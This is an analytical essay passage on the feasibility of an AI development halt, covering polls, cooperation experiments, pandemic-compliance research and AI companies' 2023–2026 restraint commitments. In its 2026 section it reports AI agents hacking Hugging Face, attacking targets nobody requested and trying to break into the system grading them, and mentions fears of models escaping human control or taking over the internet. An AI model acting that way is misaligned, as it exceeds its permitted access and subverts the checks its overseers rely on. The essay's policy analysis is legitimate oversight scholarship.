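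Sponsors also choose what to ask. In July 2023 YouGov polled about 1,000 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a group that wants stricter regulation, and 72% preferred to slow AI down while 8% preferred to speed it up. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who would end a halt once safety and control were proven with people who would never end it, so the two groups would agree on starting a halt but might later disagree about ending it.

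A 2025 Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults came closer to asking about a tradeoff. In it, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. The result is more convincing because the survey's sponsor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, had no obvious interest in it: the think tank wants the United States to stay ahead in technology. Still, the only drawback in the question was slower AI development, which many people would not consider a drawback.

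British opinion looks similar. In January 2025 YouGov polled about 2,300 adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, and 60% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

People in China are much more positive about AI than Americans are. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents said products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos's Chinese samples are more urban and educated than the country as a whole, which may explain part of the gap. In 2023 the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, a research group in Beijing, asked people in China about the open letter. Most wanted ethics and safety rules for large AI models, but only a minority supported a pause. Chinese leaders don't need to win elections, so they could join a halt the public disliked or leave one it liked.

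### Would support depend on cost, length or China?

In a survey experiment, researchers show randomly chosen groups different versions of a policy to see which details change support. Few have done this for AI halts. The most similar experiments are about climate treaties, which also require countries to give something up for a shared benefit that rivals might not help provide.

In a 2013 study, the political scientists Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve showed people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany pairs of imaginary climate treaties. Support fell as the cost to households rose, and it rose with the number of countries taking part. But in "Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change" (2014), Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz found little public enthusiasm for making a country's restraint depend on that of others. People preferred that their own country keep its promise and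 put pressure on countries that broke theirs, for example through sanctions.

An AI halt might test that patience more severely, because a country could gain far more by cheating on it than by burning extra coal. Supporters of a halt can expect people to prefer one that includes China, but these studies don't show how many would keep supporting it if China left.

*Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* describes a German experiment in which a longer duration reduced public acceptance of a lockdown more than anything else did, while its scope and flexibility made little difference. In a Spanish survey, people were also less willing to stay confined the longer it would last. People in both countries knew what a lockdown felt like or could easily imagine it. An AI halt would restrict most people much less, so a long one may seem more acceptable.

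### Why cooperation fades in laboratory games

Economists study cooperation with public goods games, in which everyone gains if all contribute but each person does better by holding back. The best-known version comes from Fehr and Gächter's *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999), which put people into groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens a round. Players could keep their tokens or put any number into a shared project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the group received 1.6.

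Each player ended the round with 32 tokens if all four contributed everything, and with 20 if nobody contributed. A player who kept everything while the other three contributed fully got 44, and the others got 24 each. A selfish player would therefore contribute nothing, whatever the others did.

Each group knew in advance that it would play ten rounds. Without punishment, contributions fell to very low levels. By the last round, between 53% and 75% of players contributed nothing, and most of the rest gave little.

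In another set of ten rounds, players could see what each group member contributed and pay to punish them. Each punishment point took away 10% of a player's income for that round. The first point cost the punisher one token, and further points to the same player cost progressively more. If the three contributors each spent one token to punish a player who had kept everything, that player's income would fall from 44 tokens to 30.8, less than the 32 they would have earned by contributing.

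When players could punish each other, average contributions stayed between 50% and 95% of their tokens. When groups stayed together for all ten rounds, 82.5% of players contributed everything in the final round. Players punished even when they were reshuffled into new groups each round and had nothing to gain later from changing anyone's behavior. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger at people who take advantage of others.

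These players kept cooperating even though they knew which round would be the last. By backward induction, their cooperation should have collapsed from the start. But governments have more at stake than a few tokens, and an angry player in Zurich could punish a cheat cheaply and without fear of retaliation.

Contributions can fall even if nobody gets tired of cooperating. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, traced the decline to people who are willing to cooperate but want to contribute a little less than others do. If everyone gives 10 tokens in the first round and then 90% of what the others gave in the previous round, they give fewer than 4 by the tenth round. Compliance with a halt could decline the same way if each company followed the rules slightly less strictly than it believed its competitors did.

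A restart can also reverse the decline. In a 1988 experiment, the economist James Andreoni let groups finish ten rounds and then told them they would play again. Contributions jumped back up in the groups that stayed together. A scheduled renewal might give parties to a halt a similar fresh start, although nobody has tested this with governments.

Like these games, a halt between a few governments would involve a small group. But the laboratory computer showed every contribution exactly, while inspectors might miss a hidden data centre. The punishment in the games also hit only the offending player, whereas under the grim trigger governments would respond to a breach by racing, which would punish everyone. Targeted penalties, such as cutting off the violator's chip supply, would be closer to what worked in the laboratory, but they might still backfire. When Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni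 and Gächter repeated the experiment in 16 cities around the world in 2008, players in some places punished the generous contributors too, and cooperation there improved much less.

### Did people tire of pandemic rules?

*A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) is the largest study of this question. It used 238,797 survey responses collected in 14 countries between April and November 2020, and mobile-phone data from 124 countries until December. It compared later months with the first month of restrictions, adjusting for how strict the rules were at each point because governments kept tightening and loosening them.

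| Behaviour | Change by the sixth month | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding gatherings (five-point scale) | −0.68 | −0.54 (eighth month) |
| Avoiding going out (five-point scale) | −0.54 | −0.46 (eighth month) |
| Wearing a mask (five-point scale) | +0.73 | +0.99 (eighth month) |
| Time at home (percentage points) | −6.8 | −6.0 (ninth month) |
| Visits to shops and leisure venues (percentage points) | +19.3 | +15.6 (ninth month) |

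People kept their distance less over time, but the decline slowed and then partly reversed. Mask wearing kept rising. Wearing a mask takes little effort and people get used to it, while staying away from friends becomes harder the longer it lasts.

An early draft, *A worldwide assessment of COVID-19 pandemic policy fatigue*, called the decline "pandemic-policy fatigue", but the published paper treats fatigue as only one of several possible causes. Money was probably not the main problem, because the decline was steeper in rich countries than in poor ones. A falling sense of danger could explain part of the decline, but it remained after Petherick and colleagues allowed for trends in deaths. The later rebound mostly disappeared with the same adjustment, which suggests that people became more careful again when more of those around them were dying.

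A successful AI halt would provide no such reminders of the danger, so supporters would have to rely on evidence from tests or on accidents with existing AI systems.

The psychologists Stephen Reicher and John Drury rejected the idea of pandemic fatigue in January 2021. In *Pandemic fatigue?*, they argued that British politicians had used it to delay restrictions and blame the public. More than 90% of people in Britain were still following the rules on hygiene, distancing and masks most of the time, and 85% supported the new lockdown. Compliance was low mainly where it required money and space. Only about 18% of people who were infected or had been in contact with someone infected fully isolated. The poorest people were much more likely to leave home than the richest, although they were just as motivated to stay in. In New York, where the city offered hotel rooms, food and pet care, as many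 as 95% isolated.

Reicher and Drury wrote before Petherick and colleagues published their study, and the two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look, because compliance can fall measurably and still stay high. Someone who goes from always avoiding gatherings to usually avoiding them drops a point on a five-point scale but still follows the rule most of the time. In Hong Kong, Du, Wang and colleagues estimated in *Pandemic fatigue impedes mitigation of COVID-19* that compliance was only 1.5% to 5.5% lower in the fourth wave than in the third.

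Fatigue does seem to exist. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* tracked people's weariness with the rules in Denmark and Germany, using 34,582 responses, and found that wearier people reported complying less. In an experiment with 1,584 people, increasing this weariness made them less willing to follow the rules. But Reicher and Drury are right that governments should look for practical obstacles before blaming people's willpower. For an AI halt, this might mean helping smaller companies with inspection paperwork, or paying researchers who lost their jobs because of the halt.

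### Believing in a rule while expecting others to break it

Petherick and colleagues found that compliance with pandemic restrictions faded less in countries where people trust one another. By about the seventh month, visits to shops and leisure venues had risen 15.5 percentage points more in low-trust countries than in high-trust ones, relative to the first month. Trust in institutions made almost no difference to the decline. Tyler's Chicago interviews had linked obedience to the perceived legitimacy of the authorities, but the pandemic findings suggest that a respected regulator may not be enough to sustain compliance.

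People can also go on believing in a rule after they stop expecting others to follow it. *Risk, sanctions and norm change* surveyed people in Lazio, the Italian region around Rome, about supermarket queues in 2021 and early 2022, while the government required people to stay at least a metre apart in public. When respondents were asked how far apart others believed people should stand, their average answer stayed between 104 and 112 centimetres. But the distance they expected others actually to keep fell from 103 centimetres to 92 by mid-November, and recovered only slightly when deaths rose again.

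Expectations of this kind affect behaviour. In a panel of young Swiss adults, *Fatigue during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that support for the measures and compliance had both fallen considerably by the second lockdown. Those who believed others were keeping the rules were more likely to keep them. In *Let’s (not) get together!*, people read about a woman invited to a party during the pandemic and predicted whether she would go. They thought she was most likely to stay at home if she expected few friends to attend and few to approve of her going. If either expectation changed, they thought she was more likely to go, so compliance was easier to undermine than to sustain.

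Compliance with an AI halt could fall in the same way even if the halt kept its legitimacy, and news coverage could make this worse. Reicher and Drury point out that headlines feature people at parties rather than people watching television at home, so the public overestimates how many break the rules. A rumour of a secret training run would likewise get more attention than a year of clean inspections. Publishing inspection results regularly might help correct the impression that violations are common.

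### When a lockdown lasts longer than people expected

The most relevant study for open-ended halts comes from Italy. In early 2020 its government announced a national lockdown until 3 April, then extended it to 13 April and again to 3 May. For *Expectations, reference points, and compliance with COVID-19 social distancing measures*, Briscese, Lacetera and colleagues (2023) surveyed separate representative samples of about 900 people in mid-March, as cases rose quickly; in early April, as they levelled off; and in late April, as they fell.

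The researchers first reminded people of the official end date and asked when they thought the lockdown would really end. They then described three possible extensions in random order: a few weeks, a few months, or an indefinite one lasting until the government no longer thought the lockdown necessary. For each, people said whether they would isolate themselves more, carry on as before, isolate less or perhaps stop following the rules.

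Most people, between 63% and 70%, said they would isolate as much as before, however long the extension. About 17% said they would isolate more, and this share barely changed with the length. The share who would isolate less rose from 12.4% for an extension of a few weeks to 19.5% for an indefinite one. The prospect of a lockdown with no end date therefore reduced intended compliance somewhat, but four in five people said they would follow the rules at least as well as before.

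Briscese and colleagues then compared people who had expected an extension of the length described with people who had expected a shorter one. When the extension was longer than expected, the ratio of people cutting back on isolation to people carrying on as before was about 1.5 times as high. When it was much longer, the ratio was twice as high. An extension shorter than expected had much less effect, leaving people no less likely to cut back and only slightly more likely to isolate more.

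People who had believed the official date reacted worst, and an extension raised their ratio to about 2.7. Among people who had already expected a few more weeks, a longer extension had no clear effect on whether they cut back their efforts, but it made them less likely to increase them.

In March, only 2.8% of Italians expected the lockdown to end on schedule, and 34% expected it to go on indefinitely. By late April, cases were falling, the end seemed close, and nearly 40% believed the new end date. Another extension would therefore have disappointed many more people than the first one did.

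It is less clear whether an indefinite extension does harm when people expect it. Before the researchers accounted for surprise, an indefinite extension raised the ratio of people cutting back by 78% compared with an extension of a few weeks. When they included detailed measures of surprise, the difference shrank to about 10%, too small to distinguish from chance. The indefinite extension also made people more likely to say they would isolate more, perhaps because a long lockdown signals a serious danger. But when the researchers grouped the surprises more coarsely, the difference in cutting back rose to about 62%. The effects of people's expectations and the extension's length are hard to separate in this survey, because anyone who didn't expect an indefinite extension is bound to be surprised by one.

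The study is also limited because it measured intentions rather than behavior, and because the researchers could not randomly assign people's expectations. Those who expected a short lockdown may have taken the virus less seriously from the start. The results held up when Briscese and colleagues controlled for fear of infection, existing compliance and whether people lived in the worst-hit regions, but other differences could remain.

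Phone data on about 170,000 Italians show that people stayed apart after the first extension of the lockdown and began to come closer together after the second. Briscese and colleagues suggest that disappointment may have contributed, but the timing doesn't fit this very well. In the survey that ended on the day of the second extension, 71% expected the lockdown to continue for a few more weeks, and it was extended by three. Warmer weather and falling cases, which the researchers also mention, seem more likely to explain most of the change.

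They advise governments to say from the start that they may extend a measure, and ideally to name the criteria for deciding. Italy's prime minister, Giuseppe Conte, gave this kind of warning about an extension in April 2020. When he extended the lockdown to 13 April, he said he couldn't promise to ease it on 14 April, according to ProMarket (2020).

China imposed its lockdowns without an end date, as IZA's *How expectations affect compliance with COVID-19 social distancing measures in Italy* notes. Its government tried to suppress every outbreak for almost three years. Protests broke out in several cities in November 2022. In early December the government suddenly dropped most of the restrictions, although many of the oldest people had not had enough vaccine doses, and a huge wave of infections followed. The lack of an end date was at most one reason the policy collapsed, because it had also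 become very expensive and officials were already losing control of the highly contagious Omicron variant. But the government had done little to prepare for lifting the restrictions, which made its sudden exit especially dangerous.

The Italian results are clearer evidence against setting an optimistic end date for an AI halt than against setting no date. If leaders promised a two-year halt and then extended it repeatedly, as Canada did with its cod moratorium, they would disappoint the people who had trusted them most. A halt that everyone expected to be long might lose less support. Scher and colleagues at least say openly that their treaty could last for decades.

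### From households to companies and governments

Unlike in a pandemic, most people would not have to change what they do every day under an AI halt. For them, a halt would be more like wearing a mask than like staying away from friends, and the pandemic evidence suggests that support for such a rule could last for years, barring a shock like the 2008 rise in petrol prices.

Public support would also not be enough to secure compliance. *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence*, a 2025 study of five protective behaviours, concluded that governments had to do more than win support for pandemic measures to get people to follow them. The gap between support and compliance would be wider under an AI halt, because the people polled would not be the ones who have the chips.

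For AI companies, which would bear large costs directly, a halt would be more like the rules on distancing. An unexpected extension might also hurt a company for reasons that have little to do with disappointment. A company that expected a long halt would plan for one, but a company that expected the halt to end in two years could keep its research team together and go on paying for data centres. An extension would turn those preparations into losses, and the company would have to choose between writing them off, lobbying against the halt and quietly breaking it.

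Governments make decisions through officials, lawyers and generals, who may be less easily discouraged than someone stuck at home. Governments also have more to gain from cheating than someone who breaks a distancing rule to see friends. And 90% compliance with distancing can slow an epidemic a great deal, but the same rate could be too low for an AI halt.

The findings on individuals apply most directly to the relatively few researchers who could advance frontier AI. Each would lose a lot, including work and often income, and each would decide whether to join a secret project or report one. That decision would probably depend on whether they thought their colleagues were following the rules, and on whether the halt had already lasted longer than anyone had told them it would. No one has yet polled them on how long they would be willing to wait.

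## How companies and governments have treated calls for restraint, 2023 to 2026

AI companies have a public record of how they treat promises of restraint, although nobody has asked their researchers how long they would wait during a pause. Since 2023 the companies have promised governments that they would test their models, published conditions under which they would stop training, and in one case withdrawn such a condition. None of them has been under a binding halt, so the record covers only promises they could drop without penalty.

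### The 2023 letter and the promises that followed

More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, but no leading developer stopped training because of it. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, had registered an AI company, xAI, earlier that month. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed and that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5. In December Google announced Gemini Ultra, which probably took more computation to train than GPT-4.

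Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because developers would not have known what to do with the time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of stronger ones. That is a fair point about alignment research, but the signatories had also wanted developers to use the six months to agree on shared safety rules, which did not require stronger models.

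Governments asked companies for voluntary commitments rather than a pause. In July 2023, seven companies made eight such commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Nine more companies joined later. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In effect, each company promised to halt under a stated condition, but it chose the condition itself and judged whether it had been met.

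In October 2023 US President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

### How well companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the commitments on how well they had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. The scores covered only what companies had disclosed, so some may have had better security than their scores reflect.

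Companies also had a mixed record of keeping the promises they made in Seoul. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 counted 12 companies that had published or updated safety frameworks during 2025. xAI missed its own deadline for the final version of its framework by about three months. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the model's safety report until weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its word, and Google denied it. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked a panel of experts to grade seven companies, and none got better than a D for its plans to keep superhuman AI under control.

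In July 2023, OpenAI promised research on controlling superintelligence 20% of the computing power it had secured. Less than a year later, it dissolved the team responsible for that work. Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that share.

Companies have tended to keep easy promises, such as publishing a policy, and to fall short on those that take money or computing power. This fits the view of Downs and colleagues that high compliance usually means an agreement required little.

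Some companies also made their promises depend on what their rivals did. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company is less likely to break a promise with such a clause, but one careless competitor could lower the standard for everyone.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic made an unusually strong promise to pause the training of more powerful models if their capabilities outran its safety measures, whatever its competitors did. The policy led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025, because the company could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. But Anthropic never paused training under the policy.

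In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its unilateral commitment. Its revised policy separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic would still delay development in some circumstances, but mainly while it was ahead of its competitors.

The company gave several reasons. It said that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had not followed with rules of their own, and that a single company could not meet some of the strictest security requirements without help. Jared Kaplan told Time that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping while competitors raced ahead. In a later statement, quoted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* by the education technology writer Downes (2026), Anthropic similarly argued that a pause by one lab would "change who the front-runner is" without creating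 the wider deliberation that was missing.

Chris Painter of METR told Time that the change was further evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The Next Web reported that in November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February decision.

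Anthropic's main argument, that pausing would hand its rivals the lead, applies only to a company acting alone, so its reversal is weak evidence that a joint halt would fail. The reversal is better evidence about who should judge an exit condition, because Anthropic wrote the test for its own pause, interpreted the results and then changed the test, and nobody outside the company had the authority to object. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes companies' safety promises somewhat firmer. It requires large developers to follow the safety policies they publish, but they may change a policy if they publish the new version with a justification.

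### Company leaders call for pacing in September 2026

By the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 AI workers had signed a letter asking the United States to help pace AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it, according to headlines collected by the newsletter The AI Daily Brief.

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September. He said he had changed his mind about speed because AI had started to accelerate AI development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

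He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult.
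- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress." He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

The evaluators matter because, as Fudenberg and Koh found, pacing may not last unless companies can quickly discover one another's hidden progress. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the technology critic Dave Karpf replied that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish the banks. An evaluator invited by a company can publish unfavorable findings but cannot fine anyone.

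Other leaders responded within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

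In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin described Anthropic and OpenAI as being in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wanted to slow down without assurance that the other would not take advantage. That sounds more like Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, because assurance wouldn't help in a prisoner's dilemma. If the leaders meant what they said, good monitoring could make punishment much less necessary. But Martin also pointed to pressure from the stock market. AI shares fell in the week after the essay, and investors can make racing attractive to an executive who would personally prefer to slow down.

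### Beijing and Washington both object

The essay also called for continued restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. On 13 September the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, described it as a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The next day Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together on AI.

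Speaking in Ireland on 13 September 2026, President Trump said the United States was ahead of China on AI and that he wanted to stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that there could be guardrails, but blamed the warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, Associated Press, 2026). The next day, The Irish Times' *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that he had called attempts to limit AI part of a "sick conspiracy" and described himself as the only guardrail it needed. He dined with Amodei on 27 September and still opposed a slowdown after the meeting (Kitson, *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development*, 2026).

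The Chinese government objected that Amodei wanted to hold China back, while the US government objected that a slowdown would let China catch up. Addressing one objection tends to strengthen the other. If the United States keeps its chip controls, China has more reason to suspect that a slowdown is meant to hold it back. If the United States drops them, Trump's fear of China catching up becomes more realistic.

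When President Xi Jinping visited the White House in late September, the United States took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two governments discuss an accident before either mistook it for a breach of a future agreement, though it wouldn't slow AI development.

### The White House accord of 29 September

Trump preferred the companies to police themselves. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight for each company that trains and deploys frontier models: the company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that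 the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to check again, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the whole process.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) writes that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

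None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI or specifies when it must stop. Companies have little to gain by breaking the accord, so good compliance with it would be little evidence of how they would treat a halt. The accord's reliance on internal checks also looked awkward on the day they signed it. The New York Times had just reported, as Basu noted, that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside auditor might have made those warnings harder to ignore, but only if someone outside the company saw the audit.

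### A chip rule, then a six-week delay

In November the US government tightened its restrictions on China. Chinese companies had been getting access to advanced Nvidia chips by renting time in data centres abroad, without having to import them. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips meant for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, unnamed sources told The Business Times.

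The rule slows Chinese companies but not American ones, so it would be hard to present as part of a shared slowdown. The US government did not try to present it that way.

Eleven days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for American law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself without human guidance), and pacing. He again rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI would bring great benefits, and that developers could make it safe. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

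The principle on pacing is closer to a halt than that suggests. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes him as favouring "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match. If safety research stalled, such a law could stop frontier training for a long time. Whether the halt was open-ended would depend on who judged the improvement and how.

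Amodei also announced that Anthropic, acting alone, had delayed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January", mainly to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

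Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company considers this wait experimental and a small first step towards a speed limit. The step does seem small, since if Anthropic trained such a model every four months, the wait would lengthen each cycle by at most 12%, and researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. METR had found a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before.

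The training delay is more substantial, since Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But outsiders can't easily tell how much progress Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use its chips for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake delay. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could settle the question by publishing how the company used its computing power before and during the delay.

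The delay shows that a company can slow down alone even after dropping its formal promise to do so. Its planned length and review make it easier for employees and investors to accept than an indefinite stop. Anthropic is also the only judge of whether to continue.

Supporters of a full pause thought the essay did not go far enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the US lead over China, so the United States could not do it alone. Lifland proposed that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that it was serious, and negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

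### Would pacing keep China behind?

China can base its suspicion of American motives on public statements. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted Amodei as writing that chip controls and related measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow it down. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society raised the difficulty more neutrally, asking what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

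Anthropic had also sought to preserve the American lead before it wanted to slow down. In July 2026 it urged the US government to tighten export controls because Chinese rivals were catching up through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). A Chinese official could reasonably read the September essay as the same policy with a safety argument added.

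Amodei answers that America needs a lead in order to slow down. He argued that if US companies slow by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead, and that chip controls widen the lead, which gives US companies more time to spend on safety. The argument is coherent, and someone who sincerely feared both dangerous AI and Chinese power might well reach the same conclusion.

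Such a plan gives China little reason to take part, however. The United States would slow down only as far as it could while staying ahead, and would also try to slow China down. China could expect to remain in second place until the end, much as Japan did under the naval ratio. An orderly resumption would therefore be worth little to China, which lowers its tolerance.

Even a slowdown that applied only to American companies could slow China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. A unilateral American pause would therefore give China a smaller advantage than Trump assumes, which makes Lifland's proposal less risky than it first appears. The US would still give up something, and so might convince Chinese leaders more than an essay could.

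Chinese leaders appear to worry about AI risk for their own reasons. Before Xi's visit, the head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, according to ABC News. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. That month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

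Berkowitz's remark in September that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt therefore looks too strong. But the Qiushi essay did not commit China to slowing down, and a government that fears AI may want more control over it just as easily as it may want less AI. That fear matters most for verification and exit tests, where both governments could have an interest in learning whether AI was safe, though they would still disagree about who should be ahead once it was.

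### Would rules written by the leaders shut out newcomers?

A company can also use safety rules against its competitors at home. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. People have accused AI companies of this since at least May 2023, when Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Critics could take his request as an attempt to block rivals and his later statement as proof that he had never wanted strict rules.

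In 2026, both opponents and supporters of stronger regulation criticized AI companies' calls for restraint. Sacks, who opposes heavy regulation, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that they had wanted regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop". The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic, according to a BBC report cited by Global Times. Karpf (2026), who wanted more government power over AI companies and objected to letting the industry regulate itself, pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

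Sacks's dare doesn't account for antitrust law. A company may slow down alone, but competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking that law. Amodei said some forms of coordination would need government support for this reason, and a company that asks for such support isn't necessarily trying to exclude anyone.

The effect on newcomers varies by rule. A speed limit at the frontier restricts the leaders most, because a company two years behind could keep catching up. Mandatory testing can burden newcomers more, because a large company can spread the expense over far more revenue. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants FAA-style testing for frontier AI releases* reports that Anthropic proposed testing for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and for companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Most small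 companies would be exempt, but a well-funded start-up could cross the computation threshold before it had earned anything.

A crackdown on distillation would favour the leaders most clearly, because copying a stronger model's abilities is one of the cheapest ways to catch up. It might also be necessary, since a pacing agreement would achieve less if anyone could reproduce the best models within months. Restrictions on open-weight models would also favour the leaders, and might be necessary for the same reason. According to The AI Daily Brief, Anthropic did not sign an industry letter defending open-source AI that OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft supported.

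Amodei opposes a broad federal law that would stop states from passing stricter rules, and thinks that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking regulatory capture would probably want both the federal law and the protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with both of Amodei's positions, although he doubts Anthropic's wider strategy and considers its safety standards badly inadequate. A cynic could reply that a large company can afford to comply with fifty sets of state rules more easily than a small one can. But without protection from lawsuits, Anthropic would also be a more tempting company to sue than a small one.

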